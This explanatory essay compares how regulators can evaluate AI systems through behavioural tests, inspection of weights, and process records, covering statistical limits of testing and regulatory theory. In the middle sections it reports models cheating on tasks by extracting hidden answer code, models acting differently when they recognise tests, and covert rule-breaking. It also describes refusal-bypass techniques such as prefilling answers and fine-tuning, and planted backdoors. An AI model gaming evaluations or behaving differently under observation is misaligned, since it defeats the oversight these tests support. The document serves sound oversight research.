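# Evidence-based regulation of AI systems: how regulators choose between behavioural tests and internal inspection

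## Behavioural tests, internal inspection and the access each needs

Evidence-based regulation of AI means using findings about an AI system to decide whether, and on what terms, people may use it. A regulator can test what the system does, examine what is inside it, or check how its developer built and handled it. Each approach needs a different kind of cooperation from the developer, and regulators rarely get all three. For example, a regulator may have to decide whether a company can release a new model when the company has sent mostly good test results but will not give access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The regulator can approve the release, refuse it, or ask for more evidence, in which case it needs to know which evidence would be worth requesting.

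In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, and its chief executive reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A White House official later told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so the public could not check what evidence it asks for.

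### Three kinds of evidence

In a behavioural test, evaluators give a system inputs and judge it by its outputs or actions under given conditions. They might ask it exam questions, try to talk it into explaining how to make a weapon, or place it in a simulated office with an email account it could misuse.

Internal inspection examines or alters a system's weights, activations or code to learn what causes its behaviour and whether the same cause could produce something worse in untested conditions. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the tester to someone allowed to crash-test a car and the inspector to someone also allowed to examine every component.

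Process evidence consists of records of how a developer designed, trained, tested and deployed a system. It shows whether the developer worked carefully and whether its claims can be trusted. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, the company's news feed ranking algorithm gave "reactions" to a post five times the weight of "likes". The change amplified emotional posts, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the training objective could have questioned the weighting much earlier.

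But such an auditor could not have predicted the feed's exact behaviour. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data or procedure can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Process records are therefore useful for raising a suspicion but are poor evidence of how the finished system acts. They do cover matters that no test of the finished system can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a company that tests models for deception, points to harm that a model might do inside the developer's offices long before release, and to risks that depend on whether the developer's monitoring covers every use of the model. Outsiders have begun to collect this kind of evidence. In November 2026 the evaluator Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal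 tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### What there is to inspect

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, performs a very long calculation using numbers called weights, of which there may be hundreds of billions. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes, and they change with every input. An inspector needs tools to interpret a file of weights, because no single number in it stands for a concept such as honesty or chemistry.

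One tool for internal inspection is the probe, a small classifier used to detect a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many honest and many deceptive texts, records the activations, and fits a formula that separates the two sets and can then be applied to new inputs. The simplest formula multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the results, and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. Anthropic used probes, together with a tool that translates activations into words, to look for signs that its model Mythos Preview was treating a situation as a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for explicit mentions in the model's written reasoning. Because a probe relies on a statistical pattern, it may detect something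 that merely accompanied deception or testing in the examples used to build it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, and an assessor can use it to undo those refusals. If a model declines to discuss a pathogen, the assessor trains a copy on a few examples of compliance and asks again. Good answers from the copy show that the original model already had the knowledge and that someone else could also remove its refusal.

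### From a chat window to the weights

An assessor with no access before release can test only the released product, with any filters the developer has added, and can report a danger only after the public is exposed to it.

Black-box access lets an assessor only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An assessor who gets this access before release can find a dangerous ability while the developer can still hold the model back. The developer can make the access much more useful without revealing the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list two ways to do this: supplying a version that was never trained to refuse requests, and letting the assessor switch off the safety filters. Either helps the assessor tell a model that cannot assist a cyberattack from one that can but declines.

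Grey-box access is partial access beyond outputs, such as access to written reasoning, output probabilities or logs. Output probabilities help an assessor measure how likely a rare answer is. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An assessor who sees only outputs could ask 1,000 times and still have about a nine in ten chance of never seeing it. An assessor who has the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is directly. Sampling is still useful because the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

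White-box access is access to a model's weights and activations, with the ability to run, alter and retrain the model. It allows an assessor to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of a given output. With an image classifier, the assessor can use gradients to adjust an image step by step towards a failure instead of searching blindly. The method is harder to apply to language models because text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by small amounts, but gradients still indicate which substitutions are worth trying. The assessor can also alter the activations directly to produce a failure for which nobody has yet found the triggering input.

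An assessor can inspect a model's internals without taking a copy of it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an assessor runs analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. They judge that this permits every technique that full access does, except the copying. A developer's refusal to hand over the weights is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse an inspection of them. Casper and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet built an interface both flexible and secure enough, and that certain outputs might let a determined assessor reconstruct the weights. Developers can also have assessors work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, sets out such an arrangement for four outside organisations, with a secure environment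 on the company's premises.

Access to documents is separate from access to the model. Casper and colleagues call it outside-the-box access, and it covers training data, source code, deployment details and the results of internal tests. A regulator may have extensive documentation of this kind but no way to prompt the model. The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and that evaluators with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or rerun failed ones. An assessor could easily learn more from two months of black-box access than from a week of access to the weights.

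Access tends to depend on who is evaluating the system. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a developer's own teams usually get white-box access, trusted outside auditors get grey-box access, regulators get grey-box or white-box access, and independent researchers and the public get black-box access.

### Where the borders blur

Some useful techniques need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, but much less than access to the weights. For example, an assessor can write the opening words of the model's answer ("Yes, the first step is") and let the model continue, which sometimes gets past a refusal. Some programming interfaces allow this, but consumer products generally do not. Developers also often hide the raw text of the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, from customers, but they can show it to an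 assessor without revealing the weights.

Testers can also edit a model's reasoning. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about whether it was being tested, and the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo Research notes that standard black-box access does not permit such edits. In principle, though, testers can make them without looking inside the model.

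Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to raw reasoning as black-box and fine-tuning on an assessor's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore learn little about what the assessor could do. A rule or contract would be clearer if it listed the operations the assessor may perform.

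### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. They worried that this would become the norm, partly through industry influence. Google, for example, had argued to the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

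They argue that an assessor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and must guess which ones matter. Those guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has planted in training). An assessor can use a finite set of queries to prove that a failure exists, but cannot prove that there are none without further assumptions.

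The results also depend on who chose the questions, because a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access also hides the system's components, so when a request fails, the assessor may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. Outputs are also a poor guide to their causes. Language models asked to explain their decisions tend to give accounts that do not match the computation behind them, so the developer has little basis for repairs beyond training on the bad examples.

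A regulator could accept all of that and still doubt that internal inspection works any better. The evidence that it does is mixed. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are stronger, and they point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on openly available models, then transferred them. This supports their claim, but it also means that a black-box auditor can get part of the benefit by practising on an open model. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

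Casper and colleagues also argue that inspection can supply evidence of absence, which testing cannot. In their example, an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Testing can only produce more conversations in which no pandering appears. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have much stronger grounds for ruling the behaviour out. The logic is sound, but the example is awkward because a capable model that has just read a user's stated politics will almost certainly represent them in its activations. The classifier will therefore succeed, and the auditor will still have the harder task of determining whether the model uses that information. Casper and colleagues described the inspection methods as imperfect and thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

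Researchers have shown that fine-tuning a large language model on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety measures. This evidence is firmer than an interpretation of the model's activations, because testers can observe the altered model's harmful behaviour directly.

Documents help an auditor decide what to test and trace a fault to the decision that caused it. Other fields have ways to contain the risk of leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules.

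Casper and colleagues conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Since 2024, researchers have tested this argument by planting faults in models and comparing the tools that find them.

Cen and Alur, writing the same year, by contrast treat black-box access as the indispensable minimum, because it yields evidence about the specific model that people will use and because a standard test still works after the developer changes the architecture. They agree that it is not always sufficient, since it doesn't provide evidence about a developer's intentions or practices, but they disagree about what level of access should be the default. They think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because regulators cannot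 tailor an audit to the internals of every system and still audit at scale.

### Access and evidence

An assessor's access to an AI system limits what they can conclude about it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm holds the logs, prompts and document store, so it can replay events and look for a corrupted entry. The company that supplied the model can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it has to reason from a substitute model and has much less confidence in its conclusion.

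More access usually lets an assessor draw a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger varies a great deal. Access to a model's weights helps little if the assessor has no reliable way to interpret them. If a model has produced working instructions for an attack, that single output can be enough to show it has the capability, without any inspection of its activations.

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had more access than a customer when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards and answers to a questionnaire, but not the weights. METR tried to estimate how long a software task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270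 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It warned that a later model showing much less of it might be better behaved, or might only be better at evading detection. It said that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

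*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state their level of confidence as well as the access they had. Its four levels express how far a sceptical outsider can rely on the findings. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

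A regulator that holds only a developer's file of test results may rank lower on any such scale than it realises. It lacks even black-box access, because it cannot query the model. It has only process evidence, which is the developer's own account of behavioural tests that the developer chose and ran. The smallest useful request the regulator can make is to run its own tests before release, on a version with the filters off and the raw reasoning visible. The developer can grant this without giving up the weights.

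## What testing can prove: statistical and computational limits

A regulator that runs its own tests on a model before release must decide how many to run and what it can conclude if the model passes them all. Both decisions depend mostly on how rare a fault the regulator wants to catch.

### How many tests it takes to see a fault

Suppose a model goes wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and testers pick their inputs at random, each one independently of the rest. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so m tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. A regulator willing to accept a probability h of missing the fault needs enough tests that

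(1 − e)^m ≤ h

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives m ≥ ln(1/h) / ln(1/(1 − e)). For small e the denominator is very nearly e itself, which leaves

m ≈ ln(1/h) / e

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction e of inputs, a regulator needs roughly 3/e tests, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. If the fault affects 1 input in 10,000, that means about 30,000 tests. Such a fault first appears after 10,000 tests on average, but a regulator that stops at 10,000 still has a 37% chance of missing it.

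The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a system passes every test. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29 trials without a failure are enough to put the rate below 10% with 95% confidence, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many tests. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion, the limit aircraft regulators set for catastrophic failures per flight hour, would take about 3 billion.

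Existing test suites are much smaller than that. Kaur (2026) examined eight widely used suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The largest has 2,100 items, and AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520. The table gives Kaur's figures for suites of those two sizes.

| How often the fault occurs | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 520 tests miss it | Chance that 2,100 tests miss it |
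|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

AdvBench is therefore a reasonable test for a fault that appears on 1 input in 100, but nearly useless for one that appears on 1 in 10,000. Kaur wants developers to report the highest failure rate that their test results can't rule out. After 520 clean results, that rate is about 1 in 174, which sounds much less reassuring than "no harmful outputs observed".

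How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator that considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and that initially thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be at a feared level or at half that level. The regulator should approve the release only after 915 clean results if the feared level is 1 in 100, and only after 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

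Real tests usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because test writers produce prompts in families, with many small variations on one template. A model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, Kaur's approximation divides the sample size by 3.4, so 30,000 prompts are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones. Grading errors also increase the number of tests needed. If the grader, often another AI model, misses half of the harmful answers, the observed failure rate halves and the regulator needs twice as many tests.

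Skilled testers can do far better than the formula because they don't pick inputs at random. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team's campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean random prompts aimed at a fault on 1 input in 1,000. But if the same campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than that one. An attack that succeeds often against unsafe models is therefore not necessarily a good test. Testers can estimate the 90% only by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results of these trials. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial, since each depends on the answers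 before it.

### When test inputs differ from real use

In the formula, e is the frequency of the fault among test inputs, but the regulator cares about its frequency among the inputs users send. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking these two frequencies, a clean test result puts no upper limit on harm in real use, because the fault may occur on inputs that are nearly absent from the test but very common afterwards.

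This can happen without anyone intending it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that passes many tests, but whose test data contain hardly any snow. A buyer who lives somewhere snowy then drives it in snow on nearly every trip.

Kaur tried to measure the gap for language models by comparing AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. The prompts are meant to imitate attacks and may do so quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

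Some statistical methods can draw more information from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a modest set of queries to the much larger number a model will receive after release. It accounts for growth in the number of queries but not for changes in what people ask.

### Srivastava's bounds on black-box testing

Srivastava asks how wrong a tester can be when test inputs and real inputs differ in this way. The model in the analysis has a hidden switch. Certain inputs, the triggers, turn it on. While it is off, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model, and while it is on, the model does harm. Four quantities describe the situation:

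- e is the share of test inputs that are triggers.
- d is the share of inputs in real use that are triggers, and is larger than e.
- L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, meaning the average harm per input in real use. Srivastava first considers a passive tester, who draws test inputs at random and sees only the outputs. Whatever method this tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models, the safe one or the unsafe one, is no smaller than

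(dL/4)(1 − e)^m

The risks of the two models differ by at least dL. With probability (1 − e)^m, none of the m tests hits a trigger, and the models give the same answers. The tester must then give the same risk estimate for both, which is wrong by at least dL/2 for one of them. The remaining factor of two in the bound comes from a cautious step in the proof, so the true error is probably larger than the bound.

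If a trigger appears in 1 test input in 100,000 but in half of all real inputs, then e is 0.00001 and d is 0.5. With L equal to 1 and 10,000 tests, the chance that every test misses the trigger is 0.905, and the expected error is at least 0.5/4 × 0.905, or 0.113. The safe model could have a risk of 0 and the unsafe one a risk of 0.5, yet after 10,000 clean tests the tester has very little basis for saying which of the two is about to be sold.

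Running 300,000 tests, the number given by the 3/e formula, lowers the bound to about 0.006. In practice, however, the regulator does not know e. There is evidence that real models can recognise tests, and if the switch responds to signs of testing, e could be close to zero.

An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier answers and may ask anything. For this tester Srivastava's bound is

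(eL/4)(1 − me)

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.000002, too small to matter in practice. It is so small because Srivastava makes clever questioning useless by scattering the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that every question has the same chance e of hitting one. Real users then also hit triggers at the rate e, which leaves hardly any risk to misjudge, as Srivastava acknowledges. The alarming figure of 0.113 therefore applies to testers who sample passively from an unrepresentative set, not to testers who can choose to test a condition they think of, such as snow.

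Srivastava gets a large gap against adaptive testers only by adding cryptography. In that version, someone in the deployment environment holds a secret for producing triggers, and a tester without it would need an infeasible amount of computing to find one. Every real input can then be a trigger while the tester does hardly better than guessing. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it applies to deliberate sabotage, a much narrower worry than an overlooked condition such as snow.

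### What the white-box result depends on

Srivastava then gives the tester a probe that reads the state of the switch from inside the model. The probe's quality, g, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1, a coin toss scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time on each kind of input scores 0.8.

The tester runs the probe on inputs from real use and corrects the count for the probe's known errors. If the 0.8 probe fires on 34% of inputs, the tester subtracts the 10% false-alarm rate, divides by 0.8 and concludes that 30% of the inputs are triggers. Combining that share with the harm observed in each state gives the deployment risk. For an estimate within r of the truth, with a probability of at most h of being further off, Srivastava derives a sufficient sample of

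18/(g²r²) × ln(12/h)

With g at 0.8 and both r and h at 0.05, the formula gives 11,250 × 5.48, or about 61,700 samples. The theorem requires that many inputs from real use and the same number from the evaluation set. The formula no longer depends on how rarely the trigger appears in testing, and Srivastava concludes that white-box probing bypasses the barriers to black-box testing.

Most of the benefit in this apparent mathematical case for internal inspection comes from the data. Srivastava's definitions let only the white-box tester draw samples from real deployment. With the same samples, the black-box tester would not need a probe and could simply run the model on real inputs, score the outputs and take the average. The main tool in Srivastava's own proof is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent scores strays from its true value. Applied to this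 simpler method, it gives a sample of ln(2/h)/(2r²), or about 740, for the same guarantee, which is roughly one eightieth of 61,700. The probe does not save any scoring either, since Srivastava's method also needs to know how harmful the outputs are.

If the white-box tester loses the real data instead, the guarantee no longer holds, because the probe can be run only on test inputs. In the example above, 10,000 test inputs contain an average of 0.1 triggers, while a probe with a 10% false-alarm rate raises about 1,000 false alarms. Substitute data help to the extent that they resemble real use. Srivastava shows that they add an error of at most tL, where t is the largest difference in any event's probability between the substitute and real data. If half of real inputs are triggers and the substitute data contain none, t is at least 0.5, and the added error can be as large as the risk being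 measured.

The other assumption is that the tester knows the probe's quality. Suppose a probe is rated to catch 90% of triggers and correctly pass 90% of other inputs, but in real use it catches only half of the triggers, and half of real inputs are triggers. The probe fires on 30% of inputs, and the tester calculates that 25% are triggers. If it catches only one trigger in ten, it fires on 10% of inputs, which is the false-alarm rate expected if there were no triggers, so the tester calculates that there are none. Collecting more data only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Measuring how many triggers a probe catches requires a collection of known triggers, and a tester who had one could run the model on it and observe the model's behaviour directly.

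The proof also contains a slip. When Srivastava corrects the harm scores for the probe's mistakes, one step leaves out a factor, the share of inputs that are triggers. The figure of 61,700 illustrates how to do such a calculation, but a regulator should not copy it into a standard.

Internal inspection may still be worth having. An inspector might find a dangerous mechanism without knowing what input sets it off, and a probe could help after release if the harm is hard to see in the outputs. Srivastava's theorem does not settle whether inspectors can do these things, which is an empirical question.

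All of these bounds concern worst cases. Srivastava assumes that the faulty model behaves exactly like a safe one on every input that is not a trigger, and says the results do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Ordinary faults probably show some signs on other inputs. A model that gives dangerous instructions when asked in one way will often be a little too helpful when asked in similar ways, and a tester can use those responses to find the fault. A regulator can reasonably use the passive bound to reject a claim that 10,000 clean tests have proved a model safe, but not to show that a particular model is dangerous.

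### Real-use data without the weights

If data from real use matter this much, a regulator might do better to ask for those data than for the model's weights. Developers already run behavioural tests on such data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the bad replies, and no step involves inspecting the model's internals.

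The underlying study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that respond differently. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous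 model did about as well overall.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may not show what people will ask of a more capable model. Outside evaluators generally cannot get the data because, as OpenAI notes, the conversations are private. When the company tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with that error are still informative, so an outside assessor with only black-box access could use the method today. A regulator could learn more by having the developer run the replay under supervision.

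A regulator that relies on a developer's test results needs a way to check them. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can verify a failure rate claimed by a developer it does not trust. In the simplest scheme, the auditor draws a fresh sample of real inputs, the developer runs and scores them all, and the auditor rescores a random selection. If there are 10,000 inputs and the developer understates the failure rate by one percentage point, at least 100 of the scores must be false. By the formula at the start of this section, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

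The scheme reduces the amount of scoring needed but not the amount of data. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for failure rates not close to 0 or 1, interaction with the developer cannot reduce the number of fresh inputs the auditor has to collect. The developer must also leave the model unchanged once the auditor starts sampling. Disagreement over what counts as a failure limits the scheme further, because the protocols work only when the discrepancy the auditor wants to detect is more than twice the average disagreement between the two sides' graders. That could be a serious restriction for a vague category such as "harmful advice".

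### Faults too rare to sample

Some faults are too rare to appear in any test sample of practical size, so researchers have tried to use a model's internals to estimate how often they occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three tiny language models of one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities of its outputs, then chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

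One group of methods uses gradients to find inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples from those, and reduces the weight of each hit by how much the search oversampled it. Another records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and extrapolates into its tail. Both beat random sampling, and the search methods generally beat extrapolation. In this setting, internal access clearly reduces the number of tests needed. But Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability of every input because they generated inputs from a formula that picked each token independently, and nobody has such a formula for what people type into a chatbot.

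*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search methods often give an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, which a regulator could mistake for proof of safety. The best earlier activation method tends to overestimate instead. Parulekar and Liu's own method is less biased in most of their comparisons, but the overestimating one can be the better choice if missing a real fault is much worse than a false alarm. Their experiments also used small models. The method in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* goes further in one respect, because it calculates a network's likely outputs from its structure without running it on any particular input, and still beats sampling. That work used simple networks with random weights.

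*Computation, not weight access* (2026) suggests that an auditor's performance depends on its budget for computation and queries rather than on access to the weights. In the study, language models audited small neural networks that make clinical predictions. An auditing model with a calculator did as well using only the networks' predictions as it did using their weights, for networks with up to 38,401 weights, the largest tested. This result may not carry over to large language models, which are millions of times bigger and which an auditor can query on only a minute fraction of their possible inputs.

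### Faults that someone has hidden

Deliberate concealment also limits what inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for certain simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted faults can go undetected even by an inspector who has the complete model and its training data.

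Saboteurs who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples do not have that option. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that, against them, an inspector with the weights can reconstruct the rule that triggers the fault, given as many labelled examples of it as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. Access to the weights does not supply those examples, so the inspector has to get them another way, usually from adversarial testing or an incident investigation.

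A regulator may also be able to deal with a planted fault that nobody can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove such a fault, or reduce its effect, without detecting it or seeing the model's code or weights. In those cases, a regulator could require this defence for every model of the relevant kind, whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

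## Theories of regulation: when to judge results, designs or processes

A regulator could prescribe a method, such as a defence against hidden faults that every developer must apply, and check that developers had used it. It could instead set a limit on harm and leave the method to developers, or require each developer to study its own risks and plan how to control them. These rules call for different evidence, so the choice of rule largely determines what the regulator needs to test or inspect.

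### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based (or design-based) regulation specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation specifies the results the firm must achieve or avoid. Management-based regulation requires the firm to identify hazards, decide how to control them and, usually, keep records of what it did.

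For a meat plant, a technology-based rule might require a certain type of refrigeration, and a performance-based rule might limit how often Salmonella turns up in the finished meat. A management-based rule would require the plant to work out where contamination could get in, set its own limits at those points and monitor them. The US Department of Agriculture issued a management-based rule for meat and poultry in 1996 because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses.

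Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best choice depends on whether the government can measure results cheaply and whether firms are alike. If it can measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, a performance-based rule lets each firm find the cheapest way to comply. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, one prescribed design can suit them all. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ, because firms then know far more than the government about what could go wrong.

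Advanced AI mostly meets those last conditions. A regulator can count how often a chatbot gives wrong answers about voting, but cannot measure a rare catastrophe before it happens. The leading developers build broadly similar models, but their methods change so fast that a prescribed technique could soon be obsolete. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) write that nearly all current Western rules for AI are management-based or risk-based, and object that such rules leave the technical content to companies. Under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a business sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and assesses its systems against them.

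The food rules had a mixed record. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet Salmonella was 10 to 60% less common than before the rule, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes. The department had also set limits on Salmonella in samples, so the decline may not be due to planning alone.

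The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. An AI regulator whose staff can read a safety plan but not evaluate it would have the same problem.

A badly designed rule can also discourage firms from looking for hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its processes will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million fixing, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not looking. An AI developer could reason the same way about testing for a dangerous ability. A regulator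 that wants developers to fix the problems they find therefore has to require them to search as well.

### Which evidence fits which rule

Behavioural tests suit performance-based rules, internal inspection suits technology-based rules, and process evidence suits management-based rules, though none of these matches is exact.

A performance-based rule is meant to limit actual harm, but a test before release measures only a proxy for it. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a generative AI model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A regulator can check this cheaply, but a model could pass and still help a user who words a dangerous request in a way the question bank doesn't cover.

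Internal inspection fits these categories least well. A building inspector can check a staircase against a design rule, but nobody can yet specify which arrangements of a model's weights are safe. Design rules for AI therefore have to cover things people can specify, such as a safety filter, an activity log or a type of model. When inspectors look for signs of deception in a model's activations, they are usually trying to predict its behaviour, so their findings are indirect evidence of performance.

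Process records are useful under any of these rules. They can show that a developer removed certain biology papers from its training data, as a technology-based rule might require, or that it ran the tests it reports. A management-based rule can also produce evidence from behavioural tests, for example by requiring developers to attack their own models and report the results.

### Simple models or targeted explanations

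A regulator could write a design rule today that bans models too complex to understand. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use an economic model of a regulator and a lender to analyse when such a ban makes sense.

The lender wants a system that accurately predicts whether applicants will repay. The regulator also wants accuracy, but has a further goal, such as reducing the difference between the scores of majority and minority applicants. The regulator cannot process the whole system, so it relies on a summary, or "explanation": a linear regression of the system's predictions on a few chosen variables. The regulator sets the regression's coefficients, and the lender picks the system it prefers among those that match them, so the lender still controls whatever the summary does not capture.

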